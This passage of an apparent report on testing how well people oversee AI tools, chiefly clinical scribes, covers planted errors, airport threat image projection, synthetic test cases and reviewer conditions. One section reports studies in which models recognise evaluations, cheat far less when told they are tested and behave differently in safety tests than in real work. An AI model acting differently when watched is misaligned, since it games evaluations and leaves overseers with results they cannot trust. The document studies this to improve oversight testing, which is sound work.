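The overall 39% doesn't transfer to clinicians, or even to professional programmers at work. Only seven participants rated themselves advanced, and they resolved 57.1% of the silent defects, while the six beginners resolved 16.7%. The tasks were short and had no real consequences. One participant said they would have checked more carefully if the stakes had been higher.

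### Artificial threats in airport X-ray screening

Airport security screeners face the same problem as overseers of a good AI system, since almost every bag they inspect is harmless. A screener might work for years without seeing a bomb, and nobody would know whether that screener could spot one. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, software that adds a pre-recorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a real passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it.

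*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains what airports gain from this. Screeners see threats often enough to keep looking for them, and they get regular feedback, which real threats are too rare to provide. The airport also gets a detection rate from ordinary shifts rather than from an examination. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum rate must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

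The method depends on the artificial threats looking real. The researchers asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of these images from one airport, and estimated from the ratings that 34% of such images looked unrealistic. Some threats seemed to pass through other objects or lay at an unlikely angle. Others were where no attacker would put them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of the images with loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with a bag. Screeners at the airport detected 88% of the artificial threats on average, but Riz à Porta and colleagues think they would probably catch a smaller share of real ones. The researchers consider the detection rate more reliable for comparing screeners, because those who do well on projected threats also do well in a separate certification test.

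A hospital could plant errors in live work in the same way, but if a clinician missed a planted dose and signed the prescription, the software would have to withdraw it before it reached the pharmacy. Airports don't need this safeguard, because a screener who misses an artificial bomb lets through an ordinary suitcase. The hospital would also have to alter notes of the clinician's own calls, since the clinician would immediately spot a ready-made note about another patient. Similarly, threat images that airports prepare and check in advance show somebody else's bag, so airports can use them only where screeners cannot see the real one.

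### Scripted errors and live errors

The coding study and the airport system both use scripted errors, which designers prepare in advance. The alternative is to let the AI work live in front of the overseer and see what it gets wrong. Scripted errors are repeatable, so every participant meets the same defect, and the hospital can use it again next year to see whether new training has helped. But designers write the errors they can imagine, and these may be tidier than the model's own errors or occur in different places.

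Live errors are natural, but the testers don't control them. A good scribe might make no serious error all morning, so the test wouldn't show whether the clinicians watching it could catch one. Someone also has to find the errors afterwards and decide what the correct answer was, which raises the same disagreements about what counts as an error that Fox and colleagues met when they searched real notes. The model may also behave differently because it is in a test.

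#### Whether models recognise tests

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured evaluation awareness by showing 12 models 746 records of AI conversations and tasks and asking which came from tests and which from real use. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real-use record, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each commercial family the newest model scored highest. Part of the score may reflect writing style, because which AI produced a real-use record explained about 11% of the variation in how test-like those records seemed.

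Li and colleagues measured what models can do when asked directly, but models do not necessarily think about tests unprompted. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that 11 of 15 models treated the task as an evaluation in fewer than 5% of their written reasoning traces, in every condition. But written reasoning may not reveal everything. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier could tell test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of each of six models. The same paper mentions an outside evaluator who declined to assess whether a leading model was misaligned because the model so often wrote that it was under evaluation.

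When a model recognizes an oversight test, the important question is whether this changes the errors that people see. In *Value Leakage* (2026), telling models that a prompt was part of an evaluation reduced a bias in the answers of almost every model tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added a similar sentence to a task that tempts agents to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the sentence and 7% with it, while the previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed (57% and 53%). The author spent a couple of days on this work and calls it very tentative, and the comparison covers a single task. If the effect holds more widely, telling a model that it is in a sandbox could leave overseers with only about a fifth as much misconduct to catch.

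The effect can also go the other way. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a study in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI compared how well six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar cases from real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models wrote that they were under evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real cases. Their beliefs about the test's purpose seem to have mattered more than recognising that it was a test. They succeeded in 61.3% of runs where they correctly guessed that the test concerned warnings, but in only 22.8% of runs where they thought they had to resist malicious instructions, presumably because they took the warning for one of them.

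The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, and there were only six models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use, so the test was still useful for comparing them. But an oversight test needs more than a ranking. If an agent ignores warnings more often in the sandbox than in real use, overseers will get more practice than they would on the job, and their results may look too good.

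Developers admit that they do not know how large the problem is. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* quotes a 2026 report in which Anthropic says that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the company's later figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. Reviewers who examined the model's internal activity concluded that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the audit records, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about the direction or size of the change in the model's behaviour, and that nobody can correct a test result for the change without this information.

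More realistic material helps, but later models may recognize a test that earlier ones did not. OpenAI warns that newer models are better at spotting synthetic data, inconsistent replies from software tools and obstacles that look staged.

#### Replaying real failures

Scripted errors avoid most of this difficulty, because a halved dose in a finished note stays halved whatever the scribe would have done that day. Testers can make these errors more natural by collecting them from real use, removing personal details and replaying them to overseers. Developers already use real material to test models. Anthropic bases some scenarios on transcripts of its own internal work, and OpenAI said in July 2026 that it had built tests from failures it had seen in long-running agents.

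A collection of known failures, though, contains the errors that somebody noticed, so it will have the fewest examples of the silent failures that oversight most needs to catch. A hospital can find some of these by having reviewers compare recordings with notes that clinicians have already signed. It can also run the scribe alongside live work and compare its failure rate there with its rate in the sandbox. If the rates differ a great deal, the hospital should not rely on the scribe's own errors in the sandbox to represent those it would make in real work.

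### Whether scenarios can cover an open-ended agent

Experienced clinicians could probably list most of the ways in which a scribe's note can be dangerous, but *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that testing before release cannot account for every problem with an agent that can use a browser, send messages and change files. Developers build agents to choose their own steps in situations that nobody has described beforehand, so nobody can list all the possible sequences of actions or all the failures. Tests of many-step behaviour are also expensive, and most organisations that use agents could not afford reliable coverage. The paper concludes that people have to judge an agent's actions while it works.

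OpenAI also accepts that it can't put a model in every possible environment. But an oversight test doesn't have to reproduce every sequence of actions. An agent could delete the wrong files with thousands of different commands, and in most cases the overseer would need to notice the same thing, that the agent was deleting something outside its task. Testers can therefore group hazards by type and severity and plant several examples from each group. The types could come from Wang and colleagues, whose scheme includes agents inventing facts, misreading or dropping information they have received, and choosing badly despite adequate information. It also covers task descriptions that are defective from the start and faults that come from tools, outside systems or handovers between agents.

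Severity should influence how many examples each group gets. An error that deletes patient records deserves several even if it is rare, because a test that copied natural frequencies might never include it. The testers then have to adjust for the changed frequencies when they estimate overall performance. The coding study's results for individual defects show how much the mixture matters. Participants resolved the refund error 75% of the time and the class-time error 8% of the time. With the same people and skills, the overall rate would be about 42% if live work contained the two errors in equal numbers, and about 15% if nine in ten errors were of the class-time kind.

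This makes sampling useful but not fully reliable, because there is no register of an agent's future failures to sample from, as pollsters have for voters. Designers draw the groups from past incidents and their own imagination, and how common each group is can change with the next version of the model. The coding study also shows that defects that seem similar can differ greatly in difficulty, so two or three examples may not represent a group. OpenAI reports that progress on its incident-based tests led to safer behaviour in real use, which suggests that past failures are a reasonable guide to some future ones. However, this is the company's account of its own model, and it does not cover the people who oversee the model.

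Mitchell and colleagues are therefore right that a set of scenarios cannot show that overseers will catch whatever an agent does. It can support a narrower claim, such as that these clinicians caught 80% of planted medication errors and 30% of planted omissions. Testers can also find out how far that skill extends beyond the list by leaving some types of failure out of the training and asking people outside the design team to write examples of them. If overseers catch the familiar types but miss most of the others, they have learned to recognize only the failures on the list, and the hospital should restrict the agent to work where that list is likely to be nearly complete.

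## Synthetic data as test material

Testers who plant a failure also have to supply the case that contains it. To hide a halved dose among accurate notes, they need a patient, a recorded call and a medical history, plus many more cases in which the scribe made no error. They often generate this material instead of taking it from a hospital's archive, because the archive has too few of the cases they want, they have no right to see the records, or nobody knows the correct answers.

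### Why testers generate cases

If an AI scribe halves a dose once in 5,000 notes, a hospital would have to check about 100,000 notes against their recordings to find 20 examples of the error. Philips had a milder version of this problem with software that writes the summary, or impression, of a radiology report. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025), the company generated synthetic reports to better represent patient groups with abnormal findings in its test data.

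Privacy is the second obstacle. TORTUS, which makes an AI scribe for British clinicians, does not routinely store recordings, transcripts or notes, as the company explains in its chapter of MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026). This protects patients but leaves TORTUS without an archive to test on. Large collections of real doctor-patient conversations exist, but researchers cannot freely obtain them.

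Synthetic data reduce the privacy problem but do not always remove it, because a generator trained on real patients' records may reproduce parts of them. Mitchell and Redrup Hill discuss how far data protection law still applies to such material in *Are synthetic health data personal data?* Under the NHS's *Governance considerations for the use of synthetic data*, a research team that generates data to match a real dataset should assess whether someone could identify a patient from the synthetic version. An attacker might reconstruct source records from the model (model inversion), work out that a particular person's record was among them (membership inference), or learn something new about a known person (attribute disclosure). In an oversight test, a patient with two rare diseases is a good test of a clinician's attention but also easy to identify, so a privacy filter that removes unusual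 records will remove some of the most useful cases.

Even a hospital with plenty of records and permission to use them may not have the correct answers. Eye2Gene is software that predicts from retinal scans which gene causes a patient's inherited eye disease. Genetic testing is inconclusive in over 40% of these cases, so nobody can say whether a clinician was right to overrule the software. With a synthetic case, the designers choose the answer first and build the evidence around it. But the case may be clearer than real ones, because the designers knew the diagnosis when they wrote the symptoms.

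### Rules, edits and generated text

In a rule-based simulation, a program follows explicit rules. It might draw an age, an illness and a prescription from tables and insert them into a template. Designers can trace every value to a rule, but the program produces only the combinations that the rules allow. NHS England's pipeline for testing Safe Summarisation, a tool that drafts summaries of hospital stays, is partly rule-based. The pipeline sets out a stay as a series of events and has a template for the note that each type of event produces. A language model then writes the notes.

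Testers can also edit real records. Philips took 20 real radiology reports and altered each by hand in five ways, for instance by swapping left and right, naming a different organ or negating a finding. An edited record keeps the untidy wording of the original, including abbreviations that a test designer would be unlikely to invent. But it also keeps the patient's history, so privacy rules still apply, and an edit may contradict another sentence that the editor overlooked.

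The third method is to have a generative model produce the whole text or image. MedSynth, for example, is a collection of artificial consultations and matching notes. Its mix of diagnoses comes from a US database of insurance claims. A model can write thousands of varied cases quickly, but it may add details that nobody asked for, which someone has to check. It could also simulate the clinician who reviews the notes, but the test would then measure the model's checking rather than a clinician's.

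### From specification to a finished case

The designers start with a specification that lists the patient groups, illnesses, consultation lengths and kinds of error they need. They use past errors to decide where to plant new ones. NHS England drew on the CREOLA study, which found fabrications in about 1.47% of the sentences in AI-written notes. Of those fabrications, 44% were serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment. Errors clustered in the sections that give the clinician's assessment and plan. Spreading planted errors evenly through the note would therefore put too few in these sections, where real errors do the most harm.

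The designers store the instructions, model version and settings with each generated case so that they can trace faults later. They then run automated checks, starting with a simple program that can reject duplicates, empty sections and contradictions such as a pregnancy in a man of 80. Checking whether a conversation sounds natural takes more judgement, so TORTUS had the language model GPT-5.2 answer yes-or-no questions about each transcript. To test whether the model could apply a question reliably, the company took ten transcripts that had passed it and had each rewritten to fail. The company considered removing any question for which the model changed its answer on fewer than 70% of the rewrites. It removed two, leaving 16.

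Expert review finds faults of a different kind. Clinicians sent NHS England written comments on its synthetic notes in two rounds, then attended a workshop where staff explained how they had made the notes and collected further criticism. The team changed the pipeline in response:

| Clinicians' objection | What NHS England changed |
|---|---|
| Some kinds of note that real records contain were missing | Added more types of event, each with its own template |
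| Notes did not record that the doctor had ruled out red-flag symptoms, the signs of a dangerous illness | Added a step that lists these symptoms and instructs the model to rule them out |
| Some reasons for admission were too vague, such as sepsis without a cause | Made the list of reasons more detailed |
| Readers could not tell what job the note's author did | Defined the roles and added sign-offs |
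| Notes were too long | Rewrote the instructions |
| Some abbreviations were unrealistic | Had a language model handle the abbreviations |

Most of these changes probably made the notes more realistic, but the second may have made them too complete. Real doctors sometimes forget to record that they ruled something out, and NHS England acknowledges that human records contain errors, including records of examinations that never took place. If every synthetic note is complete, an overseer never has to decide whether a gap in the summary comes from the AI or from the doctor's original note.

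Labelling, which establishes the correct answer for each case, should be a separate step from generation. For the hospital summaries, clinicians read synthetic records, noted the facts that a good summary should contain, and turned them into 49 questions. A language model answers each question from the full notes and again from the summary. If the notes contain the answer and the summary does not, the summary scores zero on that question. The method is good at finding omissions, but it treats the model's answers from the full notes as correct, so someone should check those answers before using them as the answer key for a test of clinicians.

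NHS England had turned to this method partly because a simpler one gave unstable results. When it ran the same notes through the summariser and an AI judge 500 times, the judge's completeness scores varied widely. The judge had not yet been calibrated against human scores to show what its own scores meant.

The final step compares the synthetic cases with real ones. NHS England's clinicians judged from experience how realistic the cases were, but the organisation did not test the summariser on real patient notes, with clinicians working under time pressure, or in a deployment across several hospitals. It also planned to check whether clinicians relied too much on the summaries, but set this aside for lack of time and established users. It therefore calls its framework plausible rather than proven in live conditions.

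### Comparing generated radiology reports with real ones

During the pilot phase of the AI Airlock, Philips compared synthetic scan reports directly with real ones. The real reports came from MIMIC-IV, a public database of de-identified records from more than 280,000 patients at a Boston hospital. Philips told a language model to keep a real report's structure, the type of scan and the reason for it, but to invent different findings. The study covered 4,000 of these synthetic reports. They had to read like the originals but describe different medical problems, because a near-copy would add little to a test and might compromise a patient's privacy.

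Philips compared the medical content of the original and synthetic reports using software that extracts standard disease codes from text. The two sets of codes differed noticeably, and several codes appeared only in the synthetic reports. Philips also used BioBERT, a language model for medical text, to score how close in meaning each synthetic report's findings were to the original's, from 0 (a major difference) to 1 (near-identical). Most pairs scored between 0.6 and 0.8, which Philips took as a sign of the variety it had asked for. That is reasonable, but neither measure shows whether the new findings make sense together; for example, a broken hip reported on a chest X-ray would still have a valid disease code.

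Two American radiologists then read 20 pairs of reports without knowing which were real, and one said they could not tell the real reports from the synthetic ones. This is encouraging for oversight tests, where participants should not be able to pick out the synthetic cases. However, the only significant correlation between the two radiologists' grades was negative (−0.52). When grading how professional the language of the real reports was, one tended to give high marks where the other gave low ones. MHRA suggests that the sample was too small or that the radiologists had too little training with the scale.

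Philips checked its automated measures against the average of the radiologists' grades, which is a weak standard if the radiologists disagree. The BioBERT score had a correlation of 0.39 with their judgement of clinical similarity (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.71), so it may track clinical similarity fairly well or not at all.

The company also had a language model score the summaries attached to the reports. When the radiologists reviewed the model's scores for 70 summaries, they agreed with 84% of the clarity scores but only 65% of the completeness scores. The model gave higher scores to summaries that contained recommendations, whether or not these were appropriate. Some summaries recommended surgery, which the radiologists thought went beyond what they would normally suggest. If testers used this model's scores as their answer key, they might penalise a radiologist for deleting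 advice that did not belong in the report.

MHRA calls the underlying danger circularity, meaning that one language model may reinforce another's errors and biases instead of checking them independently. It also found that UK device rules do not specify whether or how a manufacturer can use synthetic data as evidence, and that no guidance covered validating synthetic text. The PHG Foundation's *Synthetic data for development of AI as a medical device* has since set out an expert group's proposed core principles of fidelity, representativeness and transparency, but these are not official MHRA guidance.

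### The same safeguards on virtual and real consultations

TORTUS could go further than Philips because it ran the same software on both artificial and real cases. It tested two safeguards. The Shell compares each part of a draft note with the transcript and removes or rewrites anything the transcript doesn't support. The Context Guardrail screens additional information that clinicians type in, and is meant to block instructions that go beyond note-taking, such as a request for a diagnosis. MHRA helped to shape the questions and advised on methods, but says the company did all the testing and analysis.

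The virtual material came from 493 consultations. Actors or medical trainees played out some of them. Medical experts wrote others as scripts, and TORTUS employees read 20 of those aloud to provide audio. The company added text to the context box in every virtual case, much of it designed to push the scribe beyond its purpose. For the real material, the company processed clinicians' consultations in parallel under different settings, without keeping the data or changing the notes the clinicians received. The analysis of out-of-scope content covered 100 virtual and 580 real consultations.

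TORTUS split each note into short chunks and had GPT-5.2 examine those that the sources did not support. A chunk counted as out of scope if it could affect a clinical decision, such as a diagnosis or prescription. One note, for example, recorded that a patient had no known exposure to asbestos at work, although the transcript did not support this. A doctor who believed it might rule out an asbestos-related disease too soon.

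| Safeguards switched on | Out-of-scope chunks, virtual consultations | Out-of-scope chunks, real consultations |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| Context Guardrail only | 1.7% | 2.8% |
| The Shell only | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| Both | 0.3% | 1.2% |

The company's summary attributes reductions from 2.2% to 0.3% in the virtual tests and from 2.9% to 1.3% in real use to The Shell. The detailed results attribute them to both safeguards together and give the final real-use figure as 1.2%. The discrepancy is small because The Shell accounted for most of the reduction in both settings.

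The virtual tests correctly predicted that The Shell would help but overstated how much. With both safeguards on, out-of-scope content fell by about 86% in virtual consultations and 59% in real ones. This left roughly one out-of-scope chunk in 330 in the virtual notes and one in 80 in the real notes. An oversight test that used the virtual notes unchanged would therefore have made failures far too rare, at about a quarter of their real frequency.

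The Context Guardrail reduced out-of-scope content in the virtual tests but had no significant effect in real use. Real clinicians typed something into the box in only 15% of consultations and rarely tried to misuse it. TORTUS argues that the guardrail protects against an unlikely event with serious consequences, which is compatible with the results. But the benefit measured in tests that put a hazard into every case is not a forecast of the benefit in ordinary work.

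These results describe only the software. TORTUS requires users to review each note before it enters the patient's record, but the study did not measure what they noticed or missed. The AI judge was instructed to consider what would happen if no clinician reviewed the unsupported text.

### How synthetic cases can mislead an oversight test

When a test measures people, flaws in its cases can make them look better or worse than they are. The simplest flaw is missing rare combinations. Infections dominated TORTUS's virtual consultations, while heart conditions were the largest group in its real ones. MedSynth starts from the 2,000 most frequent diagnosis codes in its source, so diseases outside that list do not get cases of their own. Clinicians could do well on such material and still miss an error in the treatment of an unusual patient. As a check, specialists who did not write the specification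 can list dangerous combinations from incident reports and their own practice, then count how many the test contains. The designers can write the missing ones by hand.

Telltale wording, by contrast, makes errors too easy to find. On the TORTUS checklist, 10% of the MedSynth consultations contained hesitations, interruptions or unfinished sentences, compared with 100% in each of the three sets that people had acted or written. If testers generate the faulty notes with a model and take the sound ones from real work, clinicians may learn to recognise the model's smooth style and catch planted errors without comparing any note with its recording. To prevent this, testers should put sound and faulty notes through the same rewriting step. They can then give the notes to a few readers without the recordings. These readers should do no better than guessing on errors that only the recording reveals.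 If they do better, the wording still reveals the errors.

Wrong labels distort the scores. Suppose a test contains 10 notes with planted errors and 90 labelled sound, but the generator accidentally put errors in three of the 90. A clinician who finds all 13 will appear to have raised three false alarms. Expert labels can also be wrong. Octopath, an AI system that counts dividing cells in tissue samples, reportedly found 32% more of them than pathologists did, and a molecular stain supported a high proportion of its detections. A test that treated the pathologists' count as the truth would reward overseers for rejecting correct output. Two experts should therefore label each case independently from the source material, using a laboratory result or similar evidence where available. After the test, the experts should recheck every case labelled sound that several participants rejected.

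Shared blind spots are harder to detect because the automated checks agree with one another. NHS England added an invented illness, "disease X", halfway through a four-week set of synthetic notes to test whether its monitoring would register the change, but it did not. The summariser could keep working from the surrounding text, and the judging model had no information about the disease either, so neither treated it as unusual. The completeness scores fell only after the team removed the symptoms and other context from the notes. TORTUS's checklist has a similar weakness, because GPT-5.2 both rewrote the transcripts to fail each question and judged whether they had failed.

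Blind spots shared by the generator and the judge would remove some of the most important cases from an oversight test. If the generator cannot produce an error and the judge cannot recognise it, the error never reaches the answer key, although in real use only a person may be able to catch it. Using a judge from a different developer may help, but two models can be trained on much of the same text and share its gaps. A better check is to have clinicians write errors without a model's help, mix them into the cases, and measure how many the judge detects. Clinicians should also read a random sample of the cases that the judge passed, because reading only the flagged cases would not reveal what it missed.

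### Why realistic averages do not establish realistic rare cases

MedSynth scored highest of the four collections on TORTUS's checklist, averaging 90%, compared with 82% to 87% for the others. It did so despite having almost no interruptions, because it did better on other questions. For instance, its artificial patients asked clarifying questions in 85% of consultations, and its artificial doctors almost never gave long speeches. TORTUS concluded that ideal consultations score well on such checklists, whereas real ones are often less than ideal, and decided that the checklist needed rethinking.

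Synthetic data can also match the real averages but get the combinations wrong. Suppose 2% of a clinic's patients take warfarin, a blood thinner, and 10% have kidney disease. Both are more common in old age, so suppose half of the warfarin patients also have kidney disease. In 1,000 real patients, 10 would have both. A program that draws the prescription and the illness separately would produce only two on average, even with both overall shares correct. If the scribe tends to make mistakes with these patients, the test will have only a fifth as many chances to catch those mistakes.

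The TORTUS figures show a related difference in how failures are distributed. With the safeguards off, 56% of virtual notes and 39% of real ones contained something out of scope, yet the average share of out-of-scope text was lower in the virtual notes. Dividing that average by the proportion of notes affected shows that out-of-scope text made up about 4% of an affected virtual note and 7% of an affected real one. The real notes may have been shorter, or their errors may have come in clusters. Several errors in one note could make a clinician suspicious of the whole note, while the same number scattered over several notes might pass unnoticed. A test with the right average could therefore still give the wrong detection rate.

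Expert review of a small sample does little to solve this. If 40 of Philips's 4,000 reports (1%) had contained an impossible finding, a random sample of 20 would have missed all of them about 82% of the time. Comparing synthetic records with real ones has the same limit. A combination that occurs once in 1,000 real cases will be absent from a sample of 1,000 about 37% of the time, so testers could not tell whether its absence from the synthetic set was a fault.

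Testers therefore need to check cases of rare hazards individually. They can start from a real incident, change the details that might identify the patient, and ask a specialist whether the symptoms, drugs and test results could occur together. They should make several versions with different patients and wording, because ten copies of one case would mostly measure whether clinicians can recognise that case. They should also report the results for these cases separately. If 20 rare and dangerous cases sit among 980 routine ones, a clinician could miss every error in the 20 and still handle 98% of the notes correctly.

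## The people in the test and the conditions they work under

A hospital with a working sandbox and a set of checked cases still has to decide who will read the notes, and how much time, help and freedom those people get. These decisions can change the result as much as the choice of errors. An experienced doctor with a free afternoon might catch nearly every wrong dose in forty notes, but the hospital would learn little from this about how many a tired colleague would catch while signing notes between telephone calls.

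### What has to match real use

The participants should come from the group that will do the checking, including part-time and night staff. A hospital that picks only its most experienced people to get a good result may not get one. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua studied recruiters who worked with AI of varying quality. The more experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced ones with higher-quality AI.

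Participants should also receive the same training the hospital plans to give all staff. If staff will get a short video about the scribe, participants who attend a half-day workshop will be better trained than the people who will actually use it.

Limiting a test to one minute per note may match the average time clinicians spend, but at work they can skim a routine note and spend four minutes on a complicated one. Using a queue of waiting calls instead lets them divide their time this way in the test. Testers should also include other work that competes for attention, such as messages from the pharmacy. Otherwise they will measure what people can do when checking is their only job.

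People in the test also need to have the same authority to disagree with the AI as they would in deployment. Managers discouraged the Polish employment advisers from using their formal power to override the algorithm, so a sandbox without those managers would have made the advisers look freer than they were. But freedom to disagree does not guarantee good decisions. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) describes an experiment in which participants could delegate a prediction to an algorithm or to an equally accurate person. When they could not adjust the recommendation, they chose the algorithm 66% of the time. Letting them adjust it raised that share by 7 percentage points and made them more confident in their predictions, but they were less likely to adjust the algorithm's recommendations than almost identical ones from a person.

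*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reports similar problems outside the laboratory. Police have followed incorrect algorithmic advice that they were not required to follow. Judges across the United States regularly override such advice, and their decisions are usually worse as a result. Testers should therefore count both the total number of overrides and the number that improved the decision.

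A false alarm should take as much time and effort in the test as it does at work. If checking a suspect note means replaying a six-minute call while patients wait, a clinician will want a good reason to do it. In a sandbox with no queue, they can question every note without keeping anyone waiting, so their detection rate will be higher than it would be at work.

### Rare failures and long reliable runs

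Prevalence affects detection even when the overseer is alert and sensible. Suppose a clinician sees something slightly odd in a note and can either replay the call or sign. Replaying is worthwhile if the chance that the note is faulty, multiplied by the cost of missing the fault, is greater than the chance that the note is sound, multiplied by the cost of a needless replay. This is the case when

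L > (1 − p)/p × F/M

Here p is the prevalence, F is the loss from a false alarm and M is the loss from a miss. L, the strength of the clue, is how many times as often it appears in faulty notes as in sound ones.

If missing a faulty note is 50 times as bad as a false alarm and half of all notes are faulty, the clinician should replay the call whenever the clue is more than 0.02 times as common in faulty notes as in sound ones, which means replaying almost every call. If 1% of notes are faulty, the clue has to be about twice as common in faulty notes, and if 0.1% are faulty, about 20 times as common. So even a diligent clinician who follows this rule will let a larger share of faulty notes through as the scribe improves. They will also do so in a good scribe's first week if they believe it rarely fails.

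People may also stop looking for clues. Dell'Acqua concludes that workers are more likely to leave the effort to the machine when its advice is too good. Aviation psychologists found a similar pattern in flight simulators, where people missed more failures of steadily reliable automation than of automation whose reliability varied. In visual-search experiments, people missed a larger share of targets when few of the images contained one. In the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants did worse on a silent defect after a single correct task, which may reflect the same tendency.

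Dell'Acqua suggests that people and AI together may sometimes get the best results with lower-quality AI, but this need not be true of an AI scribe. If 10 notes in 100 are faulty and clinicians catch 60% of them, four faulty notes enter the record. If a better scribe produces one faulty note in 100 and clinicians catch only 30% of such notes, fewer than one enters the record on average. The better scribe leaves fewer faulty notes in the record unless clinicians' vigilance falls enough to offset its lower error rate, and a hospital can only find out by testing both scribes.

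A short test session cannot reproduce a problem that comes with long monitoring. According to The Parliament Magazine, the Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes, and it alerted its driver 0.2 seconds before the collision. A ten-minute simulator test would have ended before the dangerous part of that drive. Testers of live monitoring should place at least some failures late in a long session, after a period in which the system has made no mistakes.

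Testing clinicians at a realistic error rate takes many notes. If one note in 100 contains a planted error, a clinician who signs 100 notes provides only one observation. A hospital can reduce the work by planting errors in 20% of one group's notes and 2% of another's, with some of the same faulty notes in both sets. The first group provides enough observations to compare kinds of error, and the difference between the groups on the shared notes shows how far detection falls when errors are rarer. Errors may be rarer still in live work, so the hospital should treat even the second group's detection rate as probably too high.

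### Nurses with good and bad predictions

A test also has to vary how wrong the AI is. In a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University did this with Joint Activity Testing, a method that measures people and AI together when the AI performs well, moderately and badly. Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses took part in a simulation of remote patient monitoring.

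Each participant judged ten historical intensive-care cases under different conditions: without AI help, with a predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency care, with AI notes that highlighted relevant data, or with both. They could always see the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. They rated their concern on a ten-point scale, and the researchers considered their judgement better if they rated emergency patients higher and the others lower.

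*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), a commentary by the researchers, reports that participants' judgement was 53% to 67% better than without AI when the AI's predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. The percentages compare the change in participants' concern with how well they told emergencies from other cases without AI, and are not shares of patients.

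Suppose that nurses without AI give emergency patients an average concern rating of 7 and other patients 3, a gap of 4 points. A 53% to 67% improvement is then a shift of about 2 to 3 points in the right direction. A 100% deterioration is a shift of 4 points in the wrong direction, so an emergency patient gets a 3, the same as other patients. At 120%, the emergency patient gets a lower rating than a patient who is not in danger. The figures can't be used to work out how many nurses would have failed to call a doctor, because the participants only rated their concern.

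The researchers found that the algorithm struggled with some cases that nurses handled easily without it. When the prediction was misleading, the nurses consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and the reverse. The AI notes did not prevent these errors. Rayo says that the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, overwhelmed any effect the notes had.

An average would hide this. The middle of each range is a gain of 60% and a loss of 108%. If we assume for simplicity that every prediction is one of the best or one of the worst, and 5% are the worst kind, judgement is still about 52% better on average. The average stays positive until more than a third of predictions are that bad. A hospital that saw only the average would buy the system without learning that its nurses had become worse at judging some patients than they were without help.

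### Teachers who saw the errors marked

The nurses had to work out for themselves that a prediction was wrong. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, removed most of that difficulty. They showed each of 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with five answers and a list that marked each answer as correct or incorrect. They told each teacher that the exercise had been given 5 out of 10, randomly attributing the grade to a colleague or an AI system. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, for which the fair grade was 8, and the others saw one with a single correct answer, for which it was 2. The researchers then asked the teachers what grade they would give.

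Among the 677 teachers who saw the harsh grade, the average distance from the fair grade was 1.39 points with the colleague's label and 1.59 with the AI label. These averages differ by about 14%. The widely reported 22% comes from an estimate that adjusts for differences between the teachers. For the lenient grade, the distance was about 1.9 points with the colleague's label and 1.8 with the AI label, a difference the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

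Seeing a wrong grade affected teachers more than being told it came from an AI. The wrong grade was 3 points below the fair one, and even teachers who were told it was a colleague's settled, on average, almost halfway between the two. Some may have had their own reasons for marking the exercise down. But every grade shown to teachers was wrong, so the experiment cannot show whether those who corrected the AI more would also have wrongly changed more of its correct grades.

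Goulas and colleagues suggest that a harsh grade makes an AI seem competent. But they asked teachers for their opinions of the grader only after the teachers had chosen their own grades, so the teachers may have answered partly to justify those grades. The explanation also fits awkwardly with their finding that teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both the harsh and the lenient cases.

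In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* (2026), Megalokonomou stresses that younger, more educated and technologically confident teachers were the most likely to defer to a harsh AI grade. The label had a clear effect within those groups, but some of the differences between groups are uncertain, according to the paper. This evidence is too weak to justify choosing a school's overseers by age, but it is enough to conclude that confidence with technology is a poor reason to excuse someone from the test.

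### Whether people learn to disregard bad advice

Overseers might do badly in a first session and improve once they know the system. *Algorithmic Advice as a Credence Good* (Biermann, Horton and Walter, 2022) tested this with 1,263 participants, who repeated an estimation task with advice from an algorithm. A credence good is something whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it, and the participants could not verify the algorithm's quality. When the researchers explained how the algorithm worked, participants were better at recognising its bias but made worse decisions. Decisions improved when the researchers instead revealed the correct answer after every round.

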